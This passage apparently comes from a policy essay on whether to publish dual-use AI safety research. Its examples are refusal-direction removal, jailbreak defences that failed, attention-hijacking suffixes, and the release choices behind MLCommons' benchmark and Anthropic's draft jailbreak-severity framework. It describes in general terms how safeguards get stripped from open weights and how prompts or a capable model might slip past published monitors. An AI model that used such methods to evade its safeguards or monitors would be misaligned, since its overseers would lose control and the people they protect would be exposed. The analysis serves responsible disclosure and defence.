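Refusal may not protect agents very well even in unmodified models, though. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that refusal often fails to carry over from conversation to tool use. In its tests, 61–89% of the models' tool calls were unsafe before the researchers removed the refusal direction, and 64–78% were unsafe afterwards. Removal made little difference, apparently because the direction was already preventing few unsafe calls.

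The Combating Terrorism Center says that removing refusal behavior may not work in the largest models and can degrade them. But general knowledge survived largely intact in the four model families that Siu and colleagues tested, so developers of open models shouldn't count on degradation as a safeguard.

Publishing a monitor creates a different problem. Barez and colleagues warn that people who learn which sparse autoencoder features a monitor uses may be able to write prompts that don't activate them. This matters mainly for hosted models, since someone running their own copy can turn the monitor off. The developer of a hosted model can replace the monitor without retraining the model, and the change takes effect for every user at once.

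Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn to evade published methods, for example by spreading a computation across many components. If the model could evade the whole technique, replacing one monitor wouldn't help much. This is still speculation, but it is a reason to consider how models, as well as people, could exploit findings when deciding what to publish.

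| Finding | Access an attacker needs | Repair after release |
|---|---|---|
| A better attack objective | Some model's weights to run the search, but only a chat window to use the prompt | Possible on hosted models, but not on copies people have downloaded |
| A way to remove refusal | The model's weights | Not possible on copies people have downloaded |
| Details of a monitor | Knowledge of what it reads, and a chat window | Possible, by changing the monitor |

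### The case for openness

Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Barez and colleagues argue that people should manage the dual use of interpretability when they deploy and evaluate it, and that dual use doesn't justify restricting the research. Publishing openly lets outsiders repeat experiments and find failures that the original researchers missed.

Jailbreak defences give this argument some force. Outside researchers concluded that the original tests of circuit breakers may have overestimated how robust the method is. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found weaknesses in several recent defences for open models. These defences assume that a model has to learn harmful behaviour through fine-tuning, but pretrained models already contain a lot of harmful knowledge that a jailbreak might bring out. If nobody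 had published such failures, a developer might have trusted one of the defences and released weights that it would otherwise have kept private, and it could not have undone the release.

Supporters of openness also point out that fine-tuning could already remove safeguards before anyone had described a refusal direction, so keeping the direction secret would not have made open models safe. Others might also have soon discovered it. *Claudini* reports that AI agents can now devise better attack algorithms, which is making such rediscovery easier.

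Secrecy can also slow repairs, because developers can't fix a flaw they don't know about. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic notes a long-standing view in computer security that responsible public reports of software flaws help defenders more than attackers. That view depends on a fix reaching the people who need it. It applies fairly well to a hosted model, where one company can protect every user, but poorly to open weights, because the people most interested in misuse are the least likely to install a safer version.

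A researcher who first reports a flaw privately to the developer can get it fixed sooner than by keeping it secret. This provides much of the benefit of publishing while giving attackers little help. Publishing the flaw afterward can help other developers whose models share it, which is plausible for jailbreaks because some transfer between models. It also lets outsiders check whether the fix works.

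### The case for restraint

The first argument for restraint is that removing a model's safeguards can take little money or skill. Removing a refusal direction is simpler than fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests, and doesn't require examples of harmful replies. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under five dollars for a model with 70 billion parameters. Once someone shares the modified model, others only need to know how to run it. A finding that saves experts just an afternoon of work may therefore give novices access to a model they couldn't have produced themselves.

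Publication also can't be undone, whereas withheld details can still be released later. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, decided what to release. The consortium treated every disclosure as permanent and judged it by the worst realistic harm it could lead to, rather than the most likely harm.

This asymmetry is a reason for caution, but while a paper stays private, developers may publish more weights with the same flaw. Delay is therefore most justified when the developer knows about the problem and is working on it. If no developer has been told, delay protects people only until attackers find the flaw themselves.

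Developers could also make refusal matter less by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on language models with 6.9 billion parameters that developers had made safer during pretraining. The models resisted malicious fine-tuning even after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Someone who removed refusal from such a model would presumably gain less. But this approach requires control over the training data and a lot of computing power, and a model that can search the web may find the missing information online.

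### Does each new method add only a little risk?

Researchers who publish ways to remove refusal often argue that their own paper adds little to what attackers can already do. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they had made it marginally easier to jailbreak open models, but argued that this didn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning was already an option. In November 2026, *Centered Ablation* made a similar case for a refined version of the technique. Its impact statement says that refusal removal is already public, citing Arditi and colleagues among others, and that the new version isn't a stronger attack than existing ones. The researchers expect the new version mainly to improve safety evaluations.

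Both statements are reasonable defenses of their own papers. But in two years, refusal removal went from something researchers had to justify publishing to something others could cite as already available. Small additions can add up to a large change even if every author judges their own contribution correctly.

Suppose ten papers each cut the remaining effort of an attack by 20%. Together they leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original effort. If one research team had kept its paper private, 0.8⁹, or about 13%, would have remained, so restraint by one team would have made very little difference. The example supports shared rules for what to publish more than it supports blaming any particular author.

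The argument from marginal risk also tends to compare methods while holding the model fixed. An example in Anthropic's draft framework for grading jailbreaks shows why the comparison has to be kept up to date. In the example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. In December 2021, when the framework assumes no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new, even though the model behaves the same way.

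Refusal removal adds less risk when attackers can already get a similar model without safeguards, and more when a developer releases weights with abilities that no earlier open model had. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues wrote that the risk of misuse from the models of the time might be relatively low, but could become significant as models improved. Siu and colleagues call refusal removal a known recipe, but still think their results matter for decisions about releasing weights.

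Publishing a method and publishing a model's weights seem to require separate judgements. A researcher can ask what a new method adds to existing ones, which may well be very little. Even then, a developer about to publish a model's weights should ask what people could do with the model after modifying it with existing methods. The developer's decision probably matters more, because it determines how capable a model everyone with a known method can modify.

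Authors also have an interest in concluding that their work is safe to publish. That is a good reason to have someone else assess the more serious cases before publication, though it doesn't make the authors' arguments wrong.

### What three groups do about publication

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed accounts of safety-critical behaviour and to withhold them when the harm warrants it, but they don't say how much harm is enough. They also advise researchers to work with a deployed model's developer to fix failures before describing them. They say developers should combine several unrelated safeguards and may test them against people who know exactly how they work. A safeguard that passes such a test doesn't depend on attackers' ignorance, so less has to be kept secret.

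MLCommons had to make that decision for its own benchmark. When it tested eight open-weight models with known kinds of attack, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Maple and colleagues recommend considering how severe a weakness is, whether an attack transfers between models, whether people could use it at scale, and whether developers can patch the weakness. They distinguish information that only documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They are especially concerned about open-weight models, because no central party can patch them.

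In practice, this meant publishing some things and withholding others:

| Published | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|
| An overall grade for each model | Results for each model by type of harm or attack |
| Results by type of harm, pooled across models | The attack prompts and code |
| Results by category of attack, pooled across models | Which specific attacks the benchmark used |
| The scoring rubric and the automated judge's error rates | The judge's prompts and decision thresholds |

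MLCommons keeps the complete evidence and shares it with authorised auditors and researchers. This is a sensible compromise, but the public still has to trust those reviewers. Maple and colleagues mention one review of the attacks so far, by a member organisation. Reviews by people unconnected to MLCommons would give stronger assurance.

Withholding the attacks is partly for security, but it also keeps the benchmark meaningful for longer. If developers can train a model on the benchmark's prompts, its score may rise without the model becoming any harder to jailbreak. JailbreakBench instead requires researchers to submit their attacks openly, so that others can reproduce the results. Open prompts also make it easier for outsiders to find mistakes in the benchmark.

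Whether secrecy is the safer choice depends on who could use the information to prevent a harm, as well as on how severe the harm is. For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. It gave equal scrutiny to child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can give proper margins of error.

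Anthropic's draft framework deals with a narrower question, how serious a particular jailbreak is for cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic began working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the Fable 5 incident, which it said had revealed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks. The framework scores a jailbreak on four scales:

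- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth measures how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Assessors can raise a provisional level but can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to fix.

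The distinction between capability gain and ease of weaponization is also useful for judging research papers. A technique that gives experts nothing new can still enable people who know little about language models to carry out an attack. Arguments about marginal risk based only on what experts can do leave out this effect.

Under the framework, a technique gets the full score for discoverability once it is public, and may get zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This gives researchers a reason to report privately. The rule would also benefit a company that wanted to keep embarrassing jailbreaks quiet, so the framework would be more credible if someone other than the affected company assigned the scores. The framework doesn't cover when researchers should publish, and Anthropic presents it as an early draft open to criticism.

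### Judging a finding that helped both sides

Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same finding about attention hijacking to strengthen GCG suffixes and to block most of the suffixes they tested. They encouraged others to use it to develop new attacks and defenses. The three sets of criteria agree on some points when applied to this work.

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the risk before publishing a detailed description of a safety-critical behaviour, and the paper contains such a description. The models were small and their weights were public, the basic attack was already well known, and the paper included a defence, all of which favour publication. But Barez and colleagues also suggest testing defences against fully informed attackers, which the researchers didn't do.

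MLCommons's criteria favour publishing part of the work. The severity is probably low, since a model with two billion parameters has limited knowledge to misuse. The strengthened attack scores worse on scalability, because an attacker can reuse one suffix on many requests instead of running a new search for each. Hosts of these models could add the defence, but nobody could make people with downloaded copies use it. Under these criteria, the researchers could have published the explanation, the overall results and the defence, and shared the strongest suffixes and the code that produced them only with authorised reviewers.

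Anthropic's framework grades individual jailbreaks used for cyberattacks, so it is a poor fit for general findings. Its first question, how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, is still useful. On the models in the study, a stronger suffix would probably add nothing, which would mean level 0. If the same finding led to a suffix that worked on many hacking tasks in a leading model, the capability gain and breadth could both be high. A public suffix would also get the full score for discoverability, and a user would need little skill to paste it into a prompt.

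All three approaches therefore seem to permit publishing the explanation, and the case for withholding is strongest for ready-made suffixes and the code that produces them. This division works for attention hijacking because someone who understands the explanation still has to run a search to get a working suffix. It works less well for refusal removal because the finding takes much less work to use once someone understands it. If researchers found the same hijacking weakness in a leading hosted model, they would have good reason to tell the developer first and publish after a fix.
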